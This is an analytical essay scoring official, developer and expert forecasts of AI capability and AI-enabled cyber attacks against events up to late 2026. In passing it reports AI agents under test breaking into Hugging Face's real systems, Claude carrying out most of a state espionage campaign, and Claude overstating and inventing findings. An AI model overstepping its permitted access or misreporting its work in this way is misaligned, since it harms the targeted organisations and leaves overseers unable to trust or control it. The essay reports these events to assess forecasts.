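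These are very good results, but the study left out many of the judgements in the reports. Mandel and Barnes did not score conditional judgements, which made up about 15% of the total and resemble the NCSC's May 2025 judgement on what could happen if defences lag. Other forecasts used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to convert to a number. About a fifth of the forecasts that did have numbers had no clear outcome. To check whether the exclusions mattered, Mandel and Barnes gave the unclear outcomes partial scores, which raised the average to 0.090. When they treated the vague words as 50%, the average was 0.097.

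The forecasts might also have been accurate because their topics were easy. Both forecasts that Mandel and Barnes quote as examples predict no change: two countries would probably not start a war within six months, and distrust would almost certainly keep two parties from a stronger alliance. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), examined 2,013 forecasts that gave probabilities only in words. It again found good accuracy and underconfidence, and no support for the idea that easy topics explained the accuracy. The key judgements did as well as the other forecasts.

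However, the good scores are based on what the analysts meant by their probability words, which may differ from what readers understood. Mandel and Irwin found that accuracy falls substantially if readers rely on their own interpretation of those words. They recommended that agencies publish numerical probabilities.

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners and found them "overwhelmingly overconfident". Statements that the roughly 1,900 officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

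The difference probably arises because the officials in Friedman's study answered a survey, while a manager and usually several colleagues reviewed each Canadian assessment before anyone outside saw it. So the Canadian scores are better evidence about formal assessments than about an official's remarks in a speech or an interview.

### Analysts against amateurs and markets

The American evidence is more mixed. Lehner and colleagues scored 144 forecasts from ten documents and found them reasonably calibrated. Of 34 events that readers of the forecasts judged about 80% likely, 28 happened. But eight of the ten documents came from the private companies Jane's and Stratfor, and only two were sets of key judgements from National Intelligence Estimates.

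IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, paid for a four-year forecasting tournament. Teams gave probabilities for events ranging from changes in the oil price to clashes between China and Japan. The Good Judgment Project, a university team that recruited volunteers, won with the lowest Brier score. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best methods for combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts.

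Some participants were consistently better than others. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training in probability and working in a team predicted accuracy. Each year the project put its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters.

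In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secrets. People still repeat the claim, but *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) calls it a misconception. The firmest figures come from a comparison led by IARPA's Seth Goldstein. It covered 139 questions that both the Good Judgment Project and the intelligence agencies' internal prediction market had answered in 2013 and 2014. In that market, analysts on a classified network traded shares in possible events for points, and the price served as the forecast. The project's best method had a Brier score of about 0.15, roughly 35% lower than the market's score of about 0.23, and lower scores are better.

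However, the two figures came from different kinds of forecast. The project's method combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. The analysts used a prediction market, without these adjustments. When the project's volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, and a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse. Goldstein's team also picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

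The comparison therefore shows that combining forecasts cleverly improves accuracy, which an agency could also do with its own analysts. It provides little evidence that talented amateurs forecast better than analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, have acknowledged that they have no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They also don't know where Ignatius got his figure. Fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when he published it.

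Even in the corrected result, analysts who could read secret material did no better than volunteers who mostly read the news, which is a little uncomfortable for the agencies. A commenter on the review by technicalities and colleagues suggested that this might partly be because analysts were forecasting for fun outside their expertise, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the rouble.

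Another American comparison tested finished reports, which are closer to what ministers and presidents read. Researchers took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports from 2012 to 2014, rewrote most of them as precise questions, and put them to the same internal prediction market. Experienced analysts then read the reports and estimated the probability they implied for each event. These estimates were wrong by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 30 for the market. The reports seemed to predict too many events. Of the 24 events they appeared to give around a 70% chance, only eight happened.

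But the researchers had asked the readers for their own forecasts first, which makes the result hard to interpret. As technicalities and colleagues note, the readers whose own forecasts were most accurate also found the most accurate forecasts in the reports, with a correlation of 0.98. The readers evidently mixed their own opinions into what they read. On 22 of the 83 questions that more than one reader answered, their estimates differed by at least 50 points. The reports may have been less accurate than the market, but the study shows more clearly that experienced analysts could not agree on what the reports predicted.

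AI systems now take part in similar contests, though the best-known comparison is with superforecasters rather than analysts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters still led that benchmark overall, and were almost 50% more accurate on questions taken from prediction markets. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, calculated this percentage relative to the better score. Relative to the worse score, which is how the 35% above was calculated, the lead would be about 32%.

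### Forecasts of military technology

Far fewer technology forecasts have been scored for accuracy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from publications of the 1990s. None came from an intelligence agency. The sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an army study and an adventure novel by an American intelligence officer.

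Ten senior scientists working for the US Army scored the forecasts, with at least four assessing each one. They counted a forecast as true if a system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, gone on sale or entered use, even experimentally, and they could also give partial credit. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. This is a share of correct forecasts, so higher is better, unlike with a Brier score.

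Forecasts about information technology (sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare) did best, averaging 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Kott and Perconti cite Albright's similar finding that forecasts made in 1967 for 2000 were about 80% correct for computers and communications and less than 50% correct in other fields. He suggested this was because computing had already been improving and getting cheaper at a steady rate, which forecasters could extend. AI also has measured trends, so this is moderately encouraging for AI forecasts.

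The scoring was generous, though. When an author wrote that a technology was possible if some research succeeded, Kott and Perconti changed this to a statement that it would be available by 2020. They also dropped forecasts that were too vague. The result doesn't measure calibration, because no probabilities were left to test. Nor did they count technologies that appeared without being forecast, although they acknowledge that such misses are just as serious an error, so an agency that correctly predicted ten minor developments and missed the important one would have scored full marks.

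Bad timing also carried no penalty, so a forecast about 2020 counted as a success even if the technology arrived in 2005. Fye and colleagues, whose work Kott and Perconti summarise, used a stricter test, in which a forecast could miss the actual date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. Only 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, and 14% of longer ones.

For a two-year forecast, the stricter test would allow an error of about seven months either way, which is much closer to what a bank or a hospital needs from a forecast about AI. Hardly anyone doubts that models will eventually be able to run advanced attacks, so the NCSC's "unlikely to 2027" is useful only as a forecast of timing, which technology forecasters have been worst at predicting.

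### Why the political record may not carry over

An AI assessment contains far fewer forecasts than the Canadian study. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agency gives ten independent developments an 85% chance each. There is still an 18% chance that seven or fewer will happen, so a score of seven out of ten would be weak evidence of poor calibration. In practice, the developments are not independent. If models improve faster than the analysts assumed, most of their cautious judgements will fail together, so twenty judgements may amount to only a few separate tests.

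The outcomes of AI forecasts are also harder to settle. A fifth of the Canadian forecasts with numerical probabilities had no clear outcome, even though people mostly agree on whether a war has started or a president has lost power. They have had much less practice agreeing on what makes a cyber attack "advanced".

The most important difference is that change in AI compounds. Most governments survive the next six months, so a political analyst who expects little change will usually be right, and will learn from experience to keep expecting it. In AI, the same expectation may be nearly right after three months but badly wrong after two years. The Canadian forecasts mostly covered periods of up to about a year, while both NCSC assessments covered longer ones.

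Adjusting AI forecasts based on the record of political forecasts could make them less accurate. The Canadian analysts were underconfident, and if British analysts were too, readers should make their forecasts more extreme. The formula that Mandel and Barnes used would turn a 30% chance of fully automated attacks into 13%. But if the British analysts had underestimated how fast models were improving, the 30% forecast would already be too low, and the adjustment would lower it further.

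It is also unclear whether the skills that win political forecasting tournaments help much in forecasting AI. Technicalities and colleagues suggest, with only 40% confidence, that specialist knowledge may matter more in machine learning, and that the best forecasters in that field may be competent researchers who enjoy forecasting. Such people are more likely to work for a developer than for an intelligence agency.

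None of these studies scores an official forecast about AI. Governments can publish such scores, as Canada's did in *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2013), which covers 1,422 of the government's own intelligence forecasts. British intelligence professionals, diplomats and other officials already make anonymous forecasts on an internal government website and check how accurate they were, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*. The article describes questions about geopolitical flashpoints, but officials could use the same site to forecast whether a model will pass a particular hacking test by a particular date.

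## The agencies' AI forecasts checked against events

Nobody appears to have published scores for the British and Five Eyes forecasts about AI and hacking, so the verdicts below are unofficial. Another scorer could reasonably reach different verdicts on several forecasts. These verdicts rely on public evidence up to early December 2026, so an attack known only to the agencies could overturn some of them.

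The table covers the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, published in October 2023, the NCSC's assessments of January 2024 and May 2025, and the Five Eyes statement of June 2026. Each row describes an event and gives the probability that the analysts' wording implies on the British yardstick. A forecast counts as right if the analysts gave the event more than a 50% chance and it happened, or less than 50% and it didn't. It counts as too vague if judging it would require adding a missing definition or measurement. "To 2025" could mean the start or the end of that year, and the verdicts use the end.

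| Event | Source | Implied probability | What happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI fully automates computer hacking by 2025 | UK government, 2023 | ≈25–35% | No public case | Right |
| AI progress slows before 2025 | UK government, 2023 | ≈25–35% | No sign of a slowdown | Right |
| Open-source models overtake the best commercial ones by 2025 | UK government, 2023 | ≈10–20% | They stayed months behind | Right |
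| Less-skilled attackers manage attacks once beyond them | UK government, 2023 | ≈95% or more | A criminal with basic coding skills sold AI-generated ransomware | Right |
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks over two years | NCSC, 2024 | ≈95% or more | Serious British incidents doubled, then fell; AI's share is unknown | Too vague |
| AI makes reconnaissance and social engineering more effective | NCSC, 2024 | ≈95% or more | Attackers used AI for both | Right |
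| Novices gain "significant" uplift in targeted phishing to 2025 | NCSC, 2024 | ≈95% or more | Novices used AI, but "significant" has no measure | Too vague |
| Help with malware, exploits and lateral movement goes only to capable attackers | NCSC, 2024 | ≈80–90% | The ransomware seller was a counterexample | Wrong |
| Highly capable states gain only minimal help with lateral movement | NCSC, 2024 | None | AI did most of this work for a Chinese state group | Wrong |
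| Attackers achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | NCSC, 2024 | ≈25–35% | First clear public case in September 2025 | Right |
| Intrusions grow in volume and impact to 2027, through existing methods | NCSC, 2025 | ≈80–90% | No new class of attack, but fewer serious British incidents | Open |
| Skilled attackers use AI automation for evasion and scale by 2027 | NCSC, 2025 | ≈80–90% | A Russian espionage group did | Right |
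| AI intrusion tools reach a wider range of attackers | NCSC, 2025 | ≈80–90% | They reached lone individuals as well as states | Right |
| A technical surprise | NCSC, 2025 | ≈55–75% | Models beat a test that AISI expected to last all year | Right |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027, if defences lag | NCSC, 2025 | ≈40–50% | No agreed measure of vulnerability or lag | Too vague |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | NCSC, 2025 | ≈25–35% | Depends on the definitions | Open |
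| Frontier models exceed "current industry expectations" within months | Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026 | None | Large advances, but nobody recorded the expectations | Too vague |

Nine of the 17 forecasts were right, two were wrong, two are still open, and four are too vague to judge. Ten of the eleven settled forecasts included a probability. If each probability word is read as the midpoint of its range, those ten have an average Brier score of about 0.12, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. A single miss, on who would get help with malware, accounts for about three-fifths of the total. The Canadian political analysts scored 0.074, but ten forecasts are far too few for a fair comparison. Some of the ten were also easy, because the event had already begun when the agencies made them.

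### The volume of attacks

In January 2024 the NCSC was almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that the NCSC handled 429 incidents in its 2025 review year and classed nearly half as nationally significant, more than double the previous year's number. Officials attributed the surge to Britain's growing dependence on digital systems and to more ransomware, and did not list AI among the causes.

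In the next year, from September 2025 to August 2026, the number of nationally significant incidents fell by more than half, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in that period, and only 337 of them needed its support.

In 2024, the NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of operations would indicate that attackers had managed to use AI effectively. This is a poor test because the NCSC counts only the incidents it hears about and helps with, and because the total also depends on defenders. The test implies that attackers used AI well in 2024–25 and less well in 2025–26, the year Anthropic caught both states and lone criminals using it for much of their work.

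The forecast is probably true, but no published figure can confirm it, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI. The NCSC (2024) treated it as confirmed within the year, stating in its annual review that criminals were using AI "to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks". That statement repeats the agency's prediction almost word for word without testing it.

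### Phishing and novices

The NCSC correctly forecast that AI would improve social engineering, but this was a safe prediction, since it noted in the same document that models could already write convincing lures. It also claimed, more boldly and without giving a probability, that by 2025 AI would make it difficult for everyone, regardless of their knowledge of security, to tell whether an email or password reset request was genuine. Checking whether this came true would require an experiment on people reading emails.

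Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling AI-generated ransomware. This fits the UK government's forecast that less-skilled attackers would be able to do things they previously couldn't. It counts against the NCSC's forecast that capable groups would get the help with malware and sell the resulting tools to everyone else, because here the seller was the one with few skills.

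One seller is weak evidence that a forecast was wrong, but a larger study supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that "orchestration", roughly how well attackers got AI to carry out and coordinate the work, had replaced technical skill as what distinguished high-risk attackers from low-risk ones.

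### Advanced uses before 2025

The first clear public case of an advanced use of AI in hacking dates from mid-September 2025, eight and a half months after the NCSC's cutoff. The NCSC was therefore right that such uses were "unlikely to be realised before 2025", but it would have been wrong if it had said 2026. The NCSC never defined "more advanced uses", so someone with a lower standard might find an example from 2024.

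The NCSC was less accurate on the details. It had forecast that AI would give highly capable states minimal help with lateral movement over the next two years. Twenty months later, a Chinese state group had AI do most of that work. The NCSC had also written that training AI on good data would "remain crucial" to 2025, but the group used a commercial model and mostly tools that anyone can download. The NCSC was right that a well-resourced state would be first to use AI this way, but wrong about what the state would need. Both forecasts marked wrong in the table concern the middle stages of an attack, where the NCSC had expected AI to help least.

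### The "no breakthrough" assumption

All the January 2024 forecasts rested on the assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI within two years. If that assumption had failed, the forecasts could not be judged wrong. The assumption ruled out only AI that would transform society, and no such AI had clearly arrived by January 2026, so it held and the forecasts that missed count as errors.

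A defender of the NCSC could reply that reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, were a significant breakthrough in that direction. That would void all six forecasts, including the two that were right, and improve the average Brier score in the table from 0.12 to 0.05. An improvement that large is suspicious. If anyone can declare a breakthrough after the forecasts have gone wrong, the assumption lets the forecaster dismiss almost any bad result.

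The NCSC could have prevented this argument by explaining what had changed since its last assessment, as PHIA asks. In May 2025 the NCSC wrote that it was building on its 2024 assessment, but it didn't say in the public version which judgements had changed or whether the assumption still applied.

### Fully automated advanced attacks

The most important of these forecasts is the NCSC's "unlikely to 2027", from May 2025. The best evidence on it came six months later.

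Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. The group succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, and that people supplied 10–20% of the total effort. The human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in, using stolen credentials and the choice of what to take.

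In two examples Anthropic gives, people did even less. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours on getting into a system, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a stolen database and the person spent five to twenty minutes. If the longer reviews followed the longer runs, people supplied about 3% to 5% of the working time.

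A person still had to check Claude's claims, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. Anthropic, which had the best view of the campaign, called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks", so it did not think the event in the NCSC's forecast had happened.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers events up to August 2026. By then, every class of attacker Anthropic investigated was working in the same way. A group it linked to Russian espionage had agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it, which fulfils another NCSC forecast, about automation and evasion. In one criminal theft, which reached more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, AI agents did nearly all the work, though people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's strongest models,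 so these attackers were some way behind what was technically possible.

In July 2026, agents that AI companies were testing got into real systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

| Case | Fully automated? | Advanced? | An attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, September 2025 | No, people approved the main steps | By its targets, though less so by its methods | Yes |
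| Operations from December 2025 to August 2026 | No, people set targets and reviewed the results | Some were | Yes |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes, if starting the test doesn't count | Arguable | Only if an attack needs no hostile intent |

A sensible definition of "fully automated" lets a person choose the target as long as nobody helps afterwards. If choosing the target disqualified an attack, no spy or criminal could ever carry out a fully automated one, and only accidents like the one in July would count. Even under the looser definition, the Chinese campaign doesn't qualify, because people spent a few minutes giving approvals. That seems a small reason to exclude it, but the approvals mattered because Claude was often wrong.

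"Advanced" is no easier to judge. Anthropic called the campaign "highly sophisticated" but also reported that it depended very little on custom malware or advanced exploits. The campaign counts as advanced if judged by its targets, but may not if judged by its technique. The glossary in the NCSC's assessment covers artificial intelligence and vulnerabilities, but not "advanced" or "fully automated".

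How the July episode bears on the NCSC's forecast depends on the meaning of "attack". A 2023 UK government paper defined a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent", which would exclude the Hugging Face break-in because no person meant the agents to break in. The NCSC probably had something similar in mind, since the next sentence of its forecast is about skilled attackers remaining in the loop. Hugging Face could still fairly say that it was attacked. The 2023 paper also came closest to anticipating such an event. Its analysts were almost certain that unforeseen risks would appear, including some from the "lack of predictability of AI systems". The government has since committed £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit to deal with uncontrolled AI bots, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.

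The fairest reading is that the NCSC meant intrusions by attackers who need to do nothing after choosing a target. No public case fits that description yet, and AISI's tests don't either, because nobody was defending the simulated networks. The forecast is still open if "to 2027" includes all of that year. ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them* paraphrases it as "unlikely before 2027". On that reading, the forecast period ends this month and the forecast will probably be right.

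The NCSC's next sentence, that *skilled* attackers would need to remain in the loop, has held up less well. People did remain involved, but Anthropic found that they no longer needed to be skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks.

### What the score would be

If "unlikely" means 30%, the judgement scores (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49, if the event happened, and (0.3 − 0)², or 0.09, if it did not. Someone who counts the Hugging Face episode as the event therefore gives the NCSC a score more than five times as bad as someone who doesn't, even if they agree on what happened in July.

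Even a score of 0.49 would not show that the NCSC's analysts were poorly calibrated, because events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. An analyst who makes five independent forecasts of this kind has an 83% chance that at least one of the events will occur. Over many such forecasts, a perfectly calibrated analyst would average a score of 0.21. If none of her "unlikely" events ever happened, she should have rated them "highly unlikely" or lower.

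Three of the table's four "unlikely" forecasts have been settled, and none of those events happened. If the fourth event did happen, the rate would be one in four, the bottom of the yardstick's range for "unlikely". All four forecasts are about AI progress, so they are not really independent, but they don't suggest that British analysts misuse the word.

One miss should still raise a reader's suspicion a little. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that events the NCSC calls unlikely happen 60% of the time, and an 80% chance that they happen 30% of the time. A miss is twice as probable if her suspicion is correct, so one miss should raise the 20% to 33%. Three independent misses in a row would raise it to 67%.

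A forecast's score also depends on the agency's exact words. In November 2026 the NCSC forecast that AI-powered malware would feature in ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028. Infosecurity Magazine quotes this as "highly likely", while techUK has "likely". If no such attack occurs, the first version scores 0.72 and the second 0.42. techUK also reports that the NCSC expects that states "will be able to use AI" in cyber operations by 2028, which they could already do in 2025. In Infosecurity Magazine's version, they will use it *routinely*, and only that version is a forecast. Anyone scoring these judgements in 2028 should start with the NCSC's own account, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*.

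### Did models exceed "industry expectations"?

The June 2026 claim is the hardest to settle, although there is plenty of evidence. In the clearest case of models exceeding a recorded expectation, two models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network by 1 December, despite AISI's prediction. Around the same date, the NCSC announced "a major step change" in AI's offensive capability and wrote that frontier models' progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

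But AISI is part of the government, and the Five Eyes agencies had written about what *industry* expected. They never specified whose expectations they meant, so a scorer would have to choose. The scorer would lean towards calling the claim wrong if they chose Mark Zuckerberg's hopes for AI agents, but would call it right if they chose a typical company's security plan. The word "current" fixes the date of the expectations, but the rest of the phrase is imprecise.

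The second half of the claim was that models would "fundamentally" transform attack and defence. There is some evidence of this in defence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC sent 110,000 notifications and alerts about a single group of software flaws, which Richard Horne called the best recent example of long-tolerated weaknesses. In attack, Anthropic's cases show that operations have become faster and need fewer people, but much of that change came before June. In November Horne still insisted that AI had not invented new ways to attack. If a transformation requires new methods, it hasn't happened, but if far greater speed is enough, it could be said to have begun before the agencies predicted it.

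The claim also has no clear deadline. "Not years, it is months" might mean within a year, by June 2027, or in less than two years, before June 2028. On either reading, the claim cannot have failed by December 2026.

The last obstacle is that the yardstick does not include "anticipated", so the word has no set probability. If it meant 55%, the agencies' Brier score would be 0.20 if they were right and 0.30 if they were wrong. If it meant 95%, the scores would be 0.003 and 0.90. The result would depend mostly on the scorer's guess about what the word meant.

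The agencies were probably right that models were about to improve faster than many people had planned for. They could have received credit for this if they had called it "likely" that some model would beat a test that AISI expected to last through 2026. That forecast would have come true in less than six months, with a score of 0.12.

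## Developers' and outside experts' forecasts checked against events

Developers' forecasts are often as hard to score as the Five Eyes statement, because most give no probability either. They have the additional problem that the company that made the forecast usually measures the outcome too.

### Ninety per cent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and thought it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). This is one of the easier developer forecasts to check, with deadlines of 10 September 2025 and 10 March 2026.

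It is less clear whose code he meant. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, understood him to mean everyone's. On that reading he was badly wrong, because in January 2026 AI was writing only about 20% to 40% of the code in most businesses other than Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). The same article gives his forecast as "six to nine months", which would have moved the first deadline to December. Hindsight may have shifted the article's version of the forecast towards what happened, as it does when forecasters recall their own forecasts.

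Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) reads Amodei's forecast more charitably, as applying only to his own company. About seven months after the forecast, he made remarks to Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that several news outlets took as a claim that it had come true. Redwood, an AI safety research group, thought this was a reasonable summary of his remarks but did not believe the claim was true.

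Anthropic's later figures are hard to reconcile. Fortune (2026) reported that in late January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs the company's programming tool Claude Code, said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. The company's official figure for May was more than 80% of the code it merged. Cherny had not written any code himself for two months, so he may have been generalising from his own work, or the two figures may count different things. If Cherny was right, Anthropic reached 90% less than five months late and "essentially all" on time. If the official figure is more accurate, the company may still have been short of 90% eight months after the first deadline. Outsiders can't count the code, so only Amodei's own company can check his forecast.

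### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September it announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had done so. But people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

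This does not contradict the announcement, because OpenAI had defined the intern as a system that works under human direction. An intervention could be anything from a one-line answer to an afternoon of repairs, and the share alone doesn't show which was typical. But OpenAI chose and defined the goal, built the system and measured the result. A stricter judge with the same data could have required a system that usually finishes without help, and concluded that OpenAI had missed its goal.

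### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's forecast that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027 has just under four months left, if "early 2027" ends in March. The company's definition of powerful AI includes matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and working independently for weeks. AI may have reached that first standard in mathematics, but nobody appears to have claimed that a model already meets the definition.

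Anthropic's next model will probably come too late to fulfil the forecast, because its main training has been put off until January and would finish in April at the earliest. The forecast could still come true through a rival's model, or one that a company has trained but not released. It also still has sympathisers. On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as next year.

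Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes Anthropic's forecast precise enough to check against events and gives it a chance of about 6%. If the forecast proves wrong, that estimate will have a Brier score of 0.004. Anthropic gave no number, but "we expect" must mean more than 50%, which would score at least 0.25. Redwood's 6% applies to its own version of the forecast, though, and Anthropic, which named no test or outside judge, could prefer a looser one.

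Developers' forecasts have been more accurate than their critics tend to admit. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. He thought readers would have done well to assume that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Tripling a six-month forecast adds only a year, but Anthropic's forecast looked about 22 months ahead, and tripling that would move powerful AI from January 2027 to September 2030.

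### The expert panel

The largest regular survey of outside opinion is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, 119 respondents who work on AI policy, and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

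In November and December 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is probably "substantially underestimating" progress. Todd gives a higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, perhaps because the set of problems changes over time.

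The miss was a little smaller than the percentages make it look, because the hard section had only 15 problems at the time, according to a reader's comment under the institute's post. The experts' 14% meant about two problems, and GPT-5.2's 33% meant five. Earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them, and GPT-5.2 solved only two that no earlier model had.

The panel's forecasts of task length are better evidence, because they concern a measure that has a long history and that METR measures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When it began, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the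 survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he thought he was still on track.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, so the experts had in effect extended the older, slower trend. Their longer forecast implied oddly slow growth. They gave only an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by the end of 2030, which the horizon would reach from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 by doubling just once every three years or so. The medians of two separate questions don't have to be consistent, but it looks as if many panellists expected a sharp slowdown that they had not yet seen.

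The panel has also forecast artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists and, if so, expected that agreement around 2050. Nobody can score this forecast yet, and the forecasters will again be the judges, because the outcome depends on what the panel agrees.

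### What enthusiasts expected of 2025

Another group forecast more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of them recruited through social media and an AI newsletter. Many were early in their careers, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes.

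| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | Too low |
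| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |

The respondents' forecasts for the hacking benchmark were the furthest from the actual results. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend. Others thought developers would hesitate to publish a high score because it would attract scrutiny.

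The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cyber security, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, although three questions are too few to show much about accuracy. OpenAI also decided the outcomes, since it set the ratings.

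People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. An accurate short-term forecast is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about the 2030s.

### The scenario that its authors graded

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain's models automate programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The scenario's many figures and dates make it easier to check than almost anything a developer or an agency has published.

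*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, compares the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule. At a pace of 0.5, something that the scenario places one year after publication takes two years. The overall estimate was about 0.65. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

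This figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged the results for each category to keep that subject from dominating. This gave between 58% and 66%. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors were grading their own work and had reason to prefer the highest figure, but they used the lowest.

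One of the most important grades depends on which line counts as the forecast. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace shown in the graph published with the story, but that graph contained an error. Measured against a central path from the forecasters' own model, it was growing at 104% of the predicted pace. A strict scorer should probably use the published line, since that is what readers saw.

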